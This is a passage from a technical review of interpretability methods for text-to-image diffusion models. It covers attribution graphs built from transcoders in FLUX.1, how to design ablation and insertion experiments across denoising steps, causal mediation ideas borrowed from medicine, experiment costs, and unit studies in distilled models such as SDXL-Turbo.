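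The main model is FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image transformer that generates in four steps. Its first 19 blocks keep the prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information only through attention. Each of these blocks also has an MLP for each stream, a small network that processes every position separately. The next 38 blocks process the prompt and the image together.

MLPs make it hard to trace features because their output isn't a simple sum of effects, so Mazur and colleagues replaced the MLPs in the first 16 blocks with 32 transcoders. A transcoder learns to use a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, to predict an MLP's output from its input. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it therefore shows how the MLP turns one set of features into another.

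Each transcoder also receives the timestep $t$. It rescales and shifts the MLP's input $x$, computes the feature activations $z$, and adds up the features' output directions:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\odot(1+s_t)+b_t, \qquad z = \max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}x_{\text{mod}}+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

A feature therefore writes the same direction at every step, but its response to a given input can change with the timestep.

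The team retrained the transcoders of two layers without the timestep input to test whether it was necessary. In the text stream, the layer-6 transcoder had about twice the reconstruction error (0.0174 instead of 0.0088 at the default setting), and the layer-12 transcoder needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. In the image stream, the timestep input made almost no difference. This may be because the noise level is visible in the image, whereas the text stream starts from the same prompt at every step. The test measures only how well the transcoders imitate the MLPs, so it doesn't show whether a feature has the same role throughout the run.

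### How the graph works

To build a graph, the experimenter chooses a target feature, an image or text position, and a denoising step. The method runs the model once and saves its activations. It then freezes the attention weights and each normalisation's scale at their saved values. It adds each transcoder's error back as a fixed correction, so the frozen model gives the same output as the original.

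In this frozen model, the target's preactivation $h^*$, its value before the $\max(0,\cdot)$, is a plain sum. A source feature with activation $z$ and output direction $f$ contributes

$$A = z\,(g\odot\gamma_t)^\top f, \qquad\text{and}\qquad h^* - b^* = \sum A$$

where $g$ is the rate at which $h^*$ changes with the activations just after the source's block, $\gamma_t$ is the model's own scaling of the MLP output at that timestep, and $b^*$ is a constant. If a source has an activation of 4 and the remaining factor is −0.5, it lowers the target's preactivation by 2. The sum also includes the transcoder errors and the two inputs to the pass, the prompt and the noisy image state. The method repeats the calculation for the most influential sources, which gives a graph that reaches back to the first block.

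The contributions add up exactly to the target's value in the frozen model, but they don't explain it completely. After the method discards weak links, known features account on average for 84% of the explained quantity when the target is in the text stream, but only 46% when it is in the image stream. For image targets, another 30% comes from error terms and 12% from the inputs. The graph also can't show why one position attends to another, because the attention weights are frozen.

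Mazur and colleagues checked the graphs against the original network by ablating influential features one at a time and measuring how other features in the same pass changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing what to ablate, but the ablation is still necessary.

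### Text at the start, image at the end

Separate graphs for each step show how attribution changes during the run. For 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature, the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the fourth. FLUX.1[dev], which takes 50 steps, gave similar results at the same noise levels, with the text share falling from 77.9% to 6.1%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream still accounted for 36.1% at the lowest noise level tested.

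The final 5.4% is only part of the prompt's total influence on the feature. By the fourth step, the image state already contains the cat or the stop sign that the prompt produced. Because a graph covers one pass, it attributes everything that arrives through this state to the image, including the prompt's earlier effects.

The team tested whether timing affects the finished image by suppressing a group of text features for "cat" at either the first two steps (0 and 1) or the last two (2 and 3), on 12 prompts with 3 seeds each. Three annotators judged the images without knowing which steps were affected. Early suppression removed the cat from 26 of 36 images (72.2%), and late suppression removed it from none. With 36 images, seeing no removals is still compatible with a true late removal rate of up to about 8%.

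This is strong evidence of a difference in timing, but the intervention multiplied the features' activations by −30, which is more extreme than an ordinary ablation because these activations are never negative in normal use. The early result shows that a strong push away from "cat" can remove the cat, but a normal ablation at the same steps might do less. The late result is striking because even such a strong push failed. However, multiplying by −30 does little to an activation near zero, so the early and late pushes are equally strong only if the cat features are about as active late as they are early.

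The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the first step from that of the second. The image stream already supplied 71.4% of the attribution at the second step, so most of the effect could come from the first step.

### Do the graphs find better features to change?

Most of the other interventions in DifFRACT ran at all four steps, even though each graph describes only one. As in ConceptPrune, the steps used for selection don't match the steps used for intervention. A successful intervention is therefore evidence that the features selected from the graph are useful, but not that they matter at the step the graph describes.

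In one test, Mazur and colleagues tried to correct images in which an object appears in its usual colour instead of the one requested, such as a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed an image feature for red together with three text features. They chose the text features either from the graph or by how often they were active together with the red feature. Over 8 prompts with 30 seeds each, the requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images with the features chosen from the graph and 76.7% with those chosen by co-activity, but the difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%, but the gap was only 2.5 points when a vision-language model labelled the same images.

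The advantage was clearer in FLUX.1[dev]. Among images that were red without an intervention, the graph-based choice produced the requested colour in 81.9%, compared with 62.7% for the alternative, and destroyed the object in 7.2%, compared with 31.3%. These percentages rest only on the vision-language model's judgements.

The graphs also contain negative links, which resemble the suppressing weights of Nguyen and colleagues but connect specific features. One text feature, active on the word "dog", had many negative links to cat features. Reversing this text feature alone never turned a dog into a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Combining the two interventions at lower strengths produced a cat in 13. Reversing the text feature therefore seems to help produce a cat, although the team didn't test suppressing the dog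 features alone at the lower strength.

A control experiment is better evidence that the graph's ranking matters. Suppressing the main source of a feature for reflections removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Suppressing two other features in the same layer, with about 1% of the main source's attribution, left all 85 images unchanged. These case studies came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features, so their success rates may not be typical.

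### The missing links between steps

A DifFRACT graph stops at the noisy image state that enters the pass. If a feature at the first step caused a feature at the third, the effect would travel through the clean prediction, the sampler and the second step, and the third step's graph would include it only as part of the image input. In the notation of the first-order rule, the missing link from step $i$ to a target at a later step $j$ is

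$$\delta h^*_j \approx q_j^\top\, M_{j-1}\cdots M_{i+1}\,(1-r_i)\,\delta D_i$$

where $q_j$ is the rate at which the target's preactivation changes with the state entering step $j$. The graph doesn't supply $\delta D_i$ either. The 16 blocks it covers are followed by 41 others, and it traces a target's causes within those 16 blocks, not its consequences for the clean prediction.

A technical check in the same work suggests how much the missing part can matter. Mazur and colleagues replaced the network with the frozen version at only one step. The two versions should give identical results, so any difference comes from numerical rounding. The mean squared difference in the final latent was 0.025 when the replacement was at the first step, 0.0031 at the second, 0.00054 at the third and 0.000079 at the fourth. They attribute this pattern to later steps amplifying the early errors. They don't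 report the immediate size of the rounding errors, which may also have been larger at the first step.

Building a single graph took 46 minutes on average in FLUX.1[dev]. Following one feature through a 50-step run by building a graph at each step would therefore take about 38 hours on one processor, and the 50 graphs would have no links between them.

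## How should ablation and insertion experiments be redesigned?

An attribution score can suggest which unit to test, but to find out what the unit does, an experimenter must force it off or on during generation and examine the finished images. In a GAN, the experimenter chooses a unit, a value to force it to, and a way to measure the object. In a diffusion model, the experimenter must also choose the denoising steps at which to force the unit, and this choice affects almost every other part of the design.

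### Define the effect before measuring it

Let $Y_s(W)$ be the outcome for noise seed $s$, such as the area covered by an object, when the experimenter ablates the unit at the set of steps $W$. The effect is the average loss relative to the normal run from the same seed:

$$E(W)=\mathbb{E}_s\,[\,Y_s(\varnothing)-Y_s(W)\,]$$

A unit's measured effect also depends on the value that replaces its activation, the range of seeds and prompts, the sampler, the guidance setting and the outcome measure. Changing any of these means measuring a different quantity, so the experimenter should fix them all before running the test.

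The choice of outcome measure can change an experiment's conclusion. When Wu and Summa removed the five strongest attention sinks from each head in one layer, the score for matching the prompt rose by 0.0011 and the score for human preference fell by 0.0020. Both changes were statistically significant, so a researcher who chose the measure afterwards could report either an improvement or a loss. Measuring only the target object can also mislead. In some scenes where Bau and colleagues ablated "window" units in a GAN, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows, which a count of windows alone would have missed.

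The average causal effect for GANs combines ablation and insertion in one score. In a diffusion model, it's better to compare each separately with the normal run, because the two may be effective at different steps.

### Choose a replacement value for each step

Because a unit's typical activation can drift during the run, the experimenter should use normal runs to compute a separate replacement value for each step. For ablation, a reasonable value is the unit's mean activation at positions where the finished image doesn't contain the object, and for insertion, the mean at positions where it does. Choosing positions from the finished image avoids segmenting a blurry early prediction.

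The mean over all positions is a weaker choice for ablation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on windows, which cover 20% of the image, and 1 elsewhere. Its overall mean is 1.8. Setting it to 1.8 everywhere leaves it 0.8 above its background level across the whole image, which is a fifth of the original difference between windows and background. Setting it to zero puts it below its background level.

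Setting a unit to a constant also removes its normal variation from place to place. McGrath and colleagues avoided this in a language model by replacing a layer's output with its output on other prompts. They used 15 replacements because the effect varied considerably between them. The equivalent in a denoiser is to copy the unit's whole grid from the same step of runs without the object.

If both kinds of replacement give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on an unusual activation. Wu and Summa made a similar check by both blocking attention to the sinks and replacing the information the sinks pass on.

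### Record the immediate effect too

The finished image alone can't show why one step matters more than another. *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (2026) describes a test on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with 24 interventions per window at randomly chosen steps. The finished images moved by an average distance of 43.32 after early interventions and 6.64 after late ones. This difference may have arisen because the early interventions caused larger immediate changes, or because the steps that followed preserved more of those changes.

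The experimenter should record the shift in the clean prediction, the immediate effect, and the final effect. To summarise retention over many seeds, dividing the average final change by the average immediate change is safer than averaging each seed's ratio, because a few seeds with almost no immediate change can produce enormous ratios.

Retention measures only the size of the change. An ablation's immediate effect may persist in full but alter only the colour of the walls, so the object measure is still needed.

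### Compare with other units and other directions

Ablating random units, as Bau and colleagues did, can be too weak a control. If most of those units are nearly inactive, ablating them hardly changes anything.

A second control should shift the layer's activations by the same amount in random directions, at the same steps and positions. Even then, the immediate effects may differ, because the later layers may respond strongly to one direction and not to another. A stricter control equalises the shift in the clean prediction, as Lee and colleagues did when they compared two ways of removing objects.

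Comparisons between different sets of steps need a control for the total amount of intervention. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) compares concept removal focused on certain steps with uniform removal that has the same total budget:

$$B=\sum_t (1-\alpha(t))\,|\mathcal S_c(t)|$$

Here $\mathcal S_c(t)$ is the set of components to suppress at step $t$, and $1-\alpha(t)$ is the suppression strength. Without this control, a method that focuses on early steps could do better simply because it suppresses less in total and damages the images less.

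The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With 19 random units as controls, an ordinary unit has a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of them. Such a result is enough evidence for one unit chosen in advance, but not for a unit selected as the best of 512.

If an ablation is equally likely to remove an object or add one, the chance that all $n$ changes across the paired images go in the same direction is $2\times(1/2)^n$. Six losses and no gains are therefore enough for $p<0.05$ in a single test. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, a search over 512 units needs 15 losses and no gains. A search over 512 units at each of 50 steps needs 20, so with 100 seeds it can only detect units that remove the object from at least about a fifth of the images.

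*Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this correction in its ablation experiments, along with bootstrap confidence intervals and a calculation of the required sample size. For continuous outcomes such as area, Lee and colleagues randomly reversed the signs of the paired differences 10,000 times and counted how often the resulting average was at least as large as the observed one.

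### Single-step effects do not add up

According to the first-order rule, small changes to the state add up, but whether an object is present can depend on a threshold. Suppose a window in the image disappears once its strength falls by 1, and ablating a unit in either of two ranges of steps, $A$ and $B$, lowers that strength by 0.6. Neither ablation alone removes the window, but together they lower its strength by 1.2, which is enough to remove it.

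The interaction measures the departure from a simple sum:

$$I = E(A\cup B)-E(A)-E(B)$$

The table gives the share of images that lose the object in four hypothetical experiments.

| How the object depends on the unit | Ablate in $A$ | Ablate in $B$ | Ablate in both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It vanishes only if the unit is off in both | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| It vanishes if the unit is off in either | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
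| Half the seeds follow the first row and half the second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the seeds depend only on $A$ and half only on $B$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, single-window tests would miss an essential unit. In the second, adding the tests' scores would count the same lost object twice. The last two experiments have identical averages and no interaction on average, although the unit works quite differently in each. The experimenter can distinguish them by running all four versions (normal, $A$, $B$ and both) from every seed and comparing the outcomes within each seed.

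This is a factorial test, because it includes every combination of the windows. Three windows need eight versions and five need 32. Treating fifty steps individually would need about $10^{15}$, so the experimenter has to group them into windows. If there are still many windows, the experimenter can instead ablate each one alone, and then ablate all except that one. With five windows, this takes 12 versions instead of 32, including the normal and all-step runs. It shows whether ablating a window is sufficient to remove the object and whether it is necessary for the full effect, but it can miss effects that depend on more complicated combinations.

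In *Not All Steps Matter*, suppression during steps 0 to 5 alone lowered the success rate on prompts designed to elicit nudity from 69.8% to 37.9%, which is 62% of the reduction from suppression throughout the run. Suppression during steps 20 to 30 lowered it by only 2.3 points. The early steps clearly matter more, but the effects of suppressing different steps may not add. Suppression from step 6 onwards might achieve more than the remaining 38% of the full reduction on its own, or it might have little effect without the early suppression.

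### The same problem in medicine

Statisticians have studied this problem in patients who receive several treatments over time. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (Vansteelandt and Joffe, 2014) reviews the methods that James Robins developed for it. One example is a drug for anaemia in dialysis patients. A patient's red blood cell level depends on earlier doses, influences the next dose, and is related to survival. Simply adjusting for that level would hide any effect that earlier doses have on survival by changing it.

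The image state has a similar role in a diffusion model. Earlier ablations change it, and it then influences the unit's later activations and determines the finished image. Comparing only images whose states look alike after an early ablation would therefore hide some of that ablation's effect.

Robins's framework defines the effect of one treatment, or "blip", given everything that came before it and with all later treatments set to a reference level. If the reference level is an intact unit, the blip at step $i$ compares ablation at steps 1 to $i$ with ablation at steps 1 to $i-1$. These differences add up exactly to the all-step effect:

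$$E(\{1,\dots,N\})=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[E(\{1,\dots,i\})-E(\{1,\dots,i-1\})\big]$$

*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a similar telescoping sum by Robins that applies to any sequence of treatments. Each term, called a blip, is the effect of adding one treatment after the earlier treatments in the sequence. A single-step ablation instead measures the effect of ablating a unit when no earlier step was ablated, so single-step effects are not guaranteed to add up to the effect of ablating the unit at all those steps.

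But the importance that blips give each step depends on the order in which the ablations are added. Suppose they are added from the first step onwards. If the object vanishes only when the unit is off in both windows, the earlier window scores 0 and the later one scores 1. If either ablation is enough, the scores are reversed. Adding the ablations from the last step backwards would swap the scores in both cases. Blips are therefore useful for dividing up an all-step effect only if the order is given too.

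### Separate the direct effect from feedback

Ablating a unit early can change how active it is later. If ablating a unit that responds to windows removes the first traces of a window, its activity may stay low for the rest of the run, which would enlarge the ablation's effect. Or the unit might become more active than usual and help restore the window.

An additional run can separate this feedback from the rest of the effect. The experimenter records the unit's activations in the normal run, ablates it early, and then forces it to follow the recorded activations at all later steps. If $m$ stands for those recorded activations and $\tilde m$ for the later activations after an ordinary early ablation, the total effect is

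$$\underbrace{Y(\text{intact},m)-Y(\text{ablated},m)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{Y(\text{ablated},m)-Y(\text{ablated},\tilde m)}_{\text{feedback}}$$

Suppose that 80 of 100 normal images contain a window, 40 do after early ablation, and 70 do when the unit is ablated early and then set to its recorded activations for the remaining steps. The direct effect is a loss of 10 images with windows, and the feedback adds a loss of 30. Most of the damage therefore comes from the unit being less active later. If only 20 images contained a window in the third case, the direct effect would be a loss of 60, and the feedback would have restored 20.

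"Direct" here means only that the effect doesn't pass through the unit's own later activity. It can still pass through every other unit and all the remaining steps. McGrath and colleagues use a stricter definition that holds all other parts of the network at their normal values.

The recorded activations may also carry information about the original picture. Forcing the unit to repeat them could redraw a window at its old position, even though the rest of the image has changed. A reverse test helps identify this problem. The experimenter leaves the unit intact early, then forces its later activations to the values they had after the early ablation. If this removes far fewer windows than the feedback was estimated to remove, the effect of the later activations depends on the early ablation, and the total effect doesn't divide into two independent parts.

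In *Mediation Analysis with Time-Varying Exposures and Mediators* (2014), VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen call the corresponding medical quantities natural direct and indirect effects. These generally can't be estimated from patient data when an earlier treatment changes a variable that influences both the later steps and the outcome, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the early treatment. An experimenter can remove this obstacle in a neural network by rerunning the same seed and setting the activations directly.

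The factorial test doesn't measure feedback in the same way. It can measure the effect of early ablation when the unit is also off at later steps, but this holds the later activations at an artificial value. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that, when the two factors interact, subtracting such a "controlled" direct effect from the total effect doesn't give a meaningful indirect effect.

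### What the experiments cost

The table gives the number of denoiser passes for 512 units, 100 seeds and 50 steps, with an assumed time of 0.05 seconds per pass. Saving the state at every step of the normal runs lets a test at step 30 start from that step instead of from pure noise. Where several altered runs are identical up to some step, the count includes the shared passes only once.

| Experiment | Passes per unit and seed | Total passes | Time |
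|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation in a one-pass generator | 1 | 51,200 | 43 minutes |
| All-step ablation | 50 | 2.56 million | 36 hours |
| Five ten-step windows, one at a time | 150 | 7.68 million | 4.4 days |
| All combinations of the five windows | 570 | 29.2 million | 17 days |
| Every single step | 1,275 | 65.28 million | 38 days |
| Every pair of steps | 22,050 | 1.13 billion | 1.8 years |

A single-step ablation at step $i$ takes $51-i$ passes from a saved state, which adds up to 1,275 passes over all 50 steps. Without saved states, every test would take all 50 passes, for a total of 128 million across the whole experiment. The normal runs add only 5,000 passes. Guidance doubles all the diffusion figures if it requires a second pass at every step.

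Testing every unit at every step is possible for one layer on a group of processors, but quickly becomes impractical for a whole network or for combinations of steps.

### Use gradients to choose what to test

Gradients can estimate the effects of all units at all steps together. The experimenter generates an image and computes a smooth outcome $f$, such as the total probability that a segmentation network assigns to windows. Working backwards through the sampler then gives the rate at which $f$ changes with each activation. If $a_{u,i,p}$ is the activation of unit $u$ at step $i$ and position $p$, and $c_{u,i}$ is its replacement value, the estimated loss is

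$$\hat E_{u,i}=\mathbb E_s\sum_p (a_{u,i,p}-c_{u,i})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{u,i,p}}$$

The gradient includes the responses of all later steps, in the same way as the sum of errors that Zhong and colleagues derived. It therefore avoids the main weakness of attribution scores that use a single denoising pass.

The activations of all 50 passes may not fit in memory, but the experimenter can save only the states and recompute each pass during the backward calculation. If the backward calculation for each pass takes about twice as much compute as the pass itself, each seed needs the equivalent of 200 passes. A hundred seeds need 20,000, about 3,300 times fewer than testing every step.

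This estimate can be far off near a boundary between two kinds of image. In the earlier example with two modes at −1 and +1, a state of 1 at noise level 1 has a local retention of 0.54. The gradient predicts that a push of −1.5 will change the finished number by 0.81, but the actual change is 1.60 because the state crosses into the other mode. For a state exactly on the dividing line, the gradient predicts a change of 3.3 from the same push, but the actual change is 1.2. The gradient underestimates the effect on some seeds and overestimates it on others, and a few seeds near the line can dominate the average.

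Gradients also miss redundancy. If a window disappears only when a unit is turned off in two parts of the run, a small change in either part alone may have no effect.

Experimenters should therefore use gradient scores only to choose which units to test. They could ablate the 20 highest-scoring units and 60 random units from the remaining 492. If none of those 60 has an effect, up to about 5% of the 492, or 24 units, could still have one. Testing all 80 units in every combination of three windows of 20, 20 and 10 steps would take 1.2 million passes, less than 2% of the number needed for the full single-step search.

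### Which parts are established?

Most parts of this protocol have a precedent, but often for a different kind of intervention or in a network that runs only once.

| Part of the protocol | Use in published work | Proposed extension |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and replacement values for each step | Wu and Summa select attention sinks separately at each step | Replacement values for each unit and step, based on where the object appears |
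| Random-unit control | Bau and colleagues, in a GAN | The same test in each step window |
| Equal-size control | Lee and colleagues, for changes to the clean prediction | Random directions in the unit's layer |
| Interventions in separate windows | *Not All Steps Matter*, for concept removal | All combinations of windows for one unit |
| Timed insertion | Sammani and colleagues, by changing the prompt | Forcing a unit on in each window |
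| Holding other activations fixed | McGrath and colleagues, within one pass | Holding the same unit fixed at later steps |
| Gradient search | Bau and colleagues, in a GAN | Gradients through the whole sampler |

### A complete design for a "window" unit

Suppose a unit in a text-to-image model matches windows in rooms and also ranks highly in a gradient screen. To avoid confusion with the object, we call the three step windows the early phase (steps 1 to 20), the middle phase (21 to 40) and the late phase (41 to 50).

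The experimenter uses one set of 100 seeds to choose the unit and calculate its replacement values, then tests the unit on 100 new seeds spread over ten prompts for different rooms. The experimenter uses a deterministic sampler, keeps guidance at the model's default strength, and applies every intervention to both the prompted and unprompted runs. The main outcome is the area of the finished image that a segmentation network labels as window. The experimenter also counts paintings and mirrors, looks for changes elsewhere in the picture, and measures the immediate change in the clean prediction.

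In the ablation arm, the experimenter sets the unit to its window-free mean at every position, in each of the seven combinations of phases. Two more runs hold the unit's later activations fixed to measure feedback after early ablation. In the insertion arm, the experimenter sets the unit to its mean value for windows, but only on a patch of bare wall. The experimenter chooses this patch from the normal image by a fixed rule, before seeing any altered images. This arm excludes images without a suitable patch.

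Both arms use 19 random units and 19 random directions of equal size as controls. The full experiment takes about 1.2 million passes, or 2.4 million with guidance, which is 33 hours at the assumed speed. The controls account for 96% of the compute. Testing several candidate units from the same layer would be more efficient because they could share the random-unit controls.

| Result | What it would mean |
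|---|---|
| Only ablation in the early phase removes windows | The unit helps determine early whether windows appear, and its normal activity later doesn't bring them back |
| Late ablation changes the frames or glass, but the windows remain | The unit contributes to their details at that stage |
| No single phase matters, but ablating all three removes windows | The unit's activity in one phase can make up for its absence in another; the two-phase runs show which phases are enough |
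| Ablation in any one phase removes windows | The model needs the unit's contribution in every phase |
| Windows return when the unit follows its recorded later activations | The unit's reduced later activity caused much of the loss, or the recorded activations redrew the old windows; the reverse test helps to decide |
| Paintings replace the windows | The unit may distinguish windows from other framed objects, while other units produce the frame |
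| Ablation does nothing, but insertion adds windows | The unit can produce windows, but the model can also produce them without it |
| Ablation removes windows, but insertion adds none | The unit supports windows that are already forming, but can't create one on this patch of wall by itself |
| The controls remove or add as many windows | The images are sensitive to changes of this kind, and there is no evidence of a specific role |
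| Neither arm has an effect | The unit may be irrelevant, or self-repair, bypass, self-correction or an unsuitable measure may hide its role |

Some of these results can occur together. For example, suppose ablation removes windows only in the early phase and insertion adds them only in the middle phase. The unit's early activity is then necessary for windows in these rooms but not sufficient to add them. Its middle-phase activity is sufficient to add a window, although existing windows remain when the unit is ablated in that phase.

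## Do few-step distilled models make units as easy to study as in a GAN?

Many complications in studying a diffusion model arise because its denoiser runs many times per image. Distilled models need only one to four runs, so ablation might be as simple in them as in a GAN. Distillation trains a fast model, called the student, from an existing many-step model, called the teacher or parent.

*Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) summarises the main distillation methods. In progressive distillation, the student learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two, then becomes the teacher for the next round, so six rounds reduce 64 steps to one. Distribution matching distillation trains the student to match the overall distribution of the teacher's images, without following the teacher's path for each image. Adversarial distillation, which produced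 SDXL-Turbo, combines guidance from the teacher with a discriminator like a GAN's.

### One step and four steps are different cases

A one-step model turns noise $z$ directly into an image $x = G(z)$, as a GAN does. If ablating a unit changes the network's output by $\delta D$, the image changes by exactly $\delta D$, because no later step can shrink or enlarge the change. Each unit has one activation per position, so the experimenter needs only one replacement value and doesn't have to choose which steps to ablate. The input is pure noise, so a unit that matches trees can't be detecting trees already in the input. Self-repair and bypass can still occur, because both take place within a single pass.

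With four steps, most of the feedback remains, because three of the four passes produce a state that the network processes again. Lee and colleagues ran four distilled models on a schedule that starts at a noise level of 14.6 and falls to 4.08, 1.61, 0.69 and finally zero. Under the simplest deterministic update, the weights on the clean prediction in the four resulting states are 72%, 60%, 57% and 100%.

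Four steps are few enough, however, to test a unit at every combination of steps. The 15 combinations need a total of 26 passes per unit and seed if runs share the passes they have in common. For 512 units and 100 seeds, that is 1.33 million passes, or about 18 hours at the 0.05 seconds per pass assumed earlier. In a 50-step model, just testing each step on its own takes 38 days at the same speed. SDXL-Turbo also runs without guidance by default, so it doesn't need a second pass at each step.

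### Sparse features in SDXL-Turbo

The most detailed study of a distilled model's internal activations is by Surkov and colleagues, who looked for sparse features in SDXL-Turbo. They first ablated each of the model's 11 cross-attention blocks and chose the four that affected the image most. Ablating one of these changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects, while ablating another removed most of the colours and textures. They then trained autoencoders for each of the four blocks, using activations from one-step generation on 1.5 million prompts.

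Many of the features had recognisable effects. In an image of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, suppressing one feature removed the strings of lights in the background, and suppressing another removed the umbrellas. But these examples subtract six times the feature's activation, which leaves the feature at −5 times its normal strength. An ordinary ablation, which subtracts the activation once to cancel the feature, might have a weaker effect.

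Surkov and colleagues suggest that, of four blocks in SDXL-Turbo, one determines the composition, a later one adds local details, and the last fills in colour, texture and style. They call this a preliminary hypothesis, and the role of the remaining block is unclear. The progression seems to occur across layers within one pass, whereas a many-step model goes through a similar progression over its denoising steps. This resembles a GAN, where units in the middle layers match objects and units in the last layers match materials and colours.

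To measure the features' effects, the researchers built a benchmark of 296 prompt pairs in nine categories, such as changing an object, its colour or the style. The prompts in each pair differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. They generated both images from the same noise and used a segmentation network to find the animal in each. They repeated the bunny run while adding the pig's strongest features and subtracting some of the bunny's. They judged a method better if it brought the image closer to the target prompt, as measured by CLIP, for the same amount of perceptual change.

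Sparse features did better than individual neurons in every category except deleting objects, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere. Adding and subtracting raw activations, without an autoencoder, was also highly effective.

The weaker result for neurons matters here because the GAN procedure works on units. A single pass makes a unit's effect easier to measure, but doesn't make the unit correspond to one recognisable thing. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the FLUX.1 transformer. An automated evaluation rated sparse features as more interpretable than the network's MLP neurons.

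The title of Surkov and colleagues' paper, *One-Step is Enough*, refers to how they trained the autoencoders, but they ran the benchmark on SDXL-Turbo with four steps. They averaged each feature's activity over those steps before choosing which features to move. The benchmark is good evidence that the features affect the image, but it doesn't measure what they do in a one-pass generator or which of the four steps matters.

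### Do findings from one step carry over to longer runs?

Surkov and colleagues tested the one-step autoencoders on 100 images from four-step SDXL-Turbo and from its parent, SDXL, with 20 steps. The autoencoders still explained a large share of the variance in the activations throughout both runs. The set of active features overlapped strongly from one step to the next and stabilised quickly.

Features can change a lot over the whole run even when neighbouring steps overlap heavily. If the similarity between neighbours were 0.95 and the features kept drifting in the same direction, their similarity to the first step could fall to zero after five steps. Comparing every step with the first would show whether this happens.

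They also added features to SDXL during different parts of a 25-step run. Starting later preserved more of the original image, and features from the colour and texture block began to have an effect later than those from the composition block. In example images, features from a one-step FLUX.1[schnell] model also worked in its four-step version and in FLUX.1[dev] with 25 steps. However, the researchers found each FLUX feature at layer 18 alone, then added it to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. The images are therefore evidence that each feature's direction is useful, but not that layer 18 has the same role in both models.

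Tinaz and colleagues object that a single-step model can't show how features evolve during generation, which they consider critical for understanding diffusion. The 25-step examples support this objection. A feature's direction can carry over from SDXL-Turbo to SDXL, but the researchers had to intervene in SDXL itself to learn when the feature takes effect. A one-step dictionary may also lack features that the parent model uses only at intermediate noise levels. High explained variance limits how much of the activity these missing features could account for, but a feature that explains little variance can still control something visible.

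Gandikota and Bau found that transfer also works in the other direction. They trained small add-ons to SDXL's weights, each controlling an attribute such as age or a crayon style, and installed them unchanged in four distilled versions of the model. For the six attributes they measured, the add-ons changed the CLIP score by an average of 29% in SDXL and between 25% and 30% in the distilled versions.

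The averages hide large differences between attributes. The "smile" add-on changed the score by 20% in SDXL, 34% in SDXL-Turbo and 14% in SDXL-Lightning. Gandikota and Bau describe the variation as minor, but a more than twofold difference between two models distilled from SDXL would matter when comparing the importance of units. The experiment is strong evidence that the models represent these attributes in compatible ways, but it doesn't test individual units, because each add-on changes many weights together.

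### Does an early change last longer in a four-step model?

Lee and colleagues measured how long a change lasts while trying to remove objects from 163 photographs. For each photograph, they had a mask of the object and a second picture of the same scene without it. They added noise to the photograph and had the model redraw the masked area. At each step, they reset everything outside the mask to the original.

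At the first step, they pushed the clean prediction inside the mask 10% of the way towards the true background, then let the run continue without interference. Dividing the final change by the change in the state entering the second step gives the retention figures mentioned earlier, a median of 1.38 in four-step SDXL-Turbo and 0.30 in 50-step SDXL. The ratio didn't depend on the size of the push, as expected for changes small enough to follow the first-order rule.

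The two models differ in their weights and number of steps, and the change also enters at different noise levels. The second step begins at a noise level of 4.08 in the four-step run and about 11.7 in the 50-step run, and a change made at a higher noise level usually shrinks more. For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1, an ideal denoiser would retain 17% of the change in the four-step run and about 8% in the 50-step run. The difference in noise level therefore accounts for a factor of about two, but the measured values differ by a factor of 4.6.

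It also doesn't explain why the change grew in SDXL-Turbo. One possible reason is that distillation trains the network to predict a definite picture at high noise instead of an average of many. A small shift in the state could then alter the prediction much more than it would in the parent model.

These were deliberate pushes towards the background, and resetting the surroundings at every step may also affect retention. Ablating a unit in the same model could shift the prediction in a different direction, with different retention.

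### How much of the difference is only a smaller dose?

Lee and colleagues also measured how far a single intervention moved the finished image from the original object towards the true background. An effect of 1 would cover the full distance, so an effect of 0.0251 covers about 2.5% of it. They compared the attention edit with a direct push that shifts the clean prediction by the same distance.

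In the table, the dose is the share of that shift carried into the next state. The doses for 8-, 16- and 50-step runs are estimates that assume the standard Stable Diffusion noise schedule.

| Weights | Steps | Final effect of the attention edit | Final effect of the direct push | Dose | Direct effect divided by dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0251 | 72% | 0.035 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 8 | 0.0018 | 0.0122 | 50% | 0.024 |
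| SDXL-Turbo | 16 | 0.0018 | 0.0059 | 30% | 0.020 |
| SDXL | 4 | 0.0087 | 0.0088 | 72% | 0.012 |
| SDXL | 50 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | 11% | 0.011 |

Running the Turbo weights for 16 steps instead of 4 makes the direct effect 4.3 times smaller. The smaller dose accounts for a factor of 2.4. The remaining factor of 1.8 could come from self-correction, since the change enters at a higher noise level and passes through more steps. It could also arise because SDXL-Turbo behaves differently at noise levels that its four-step schedule skips.

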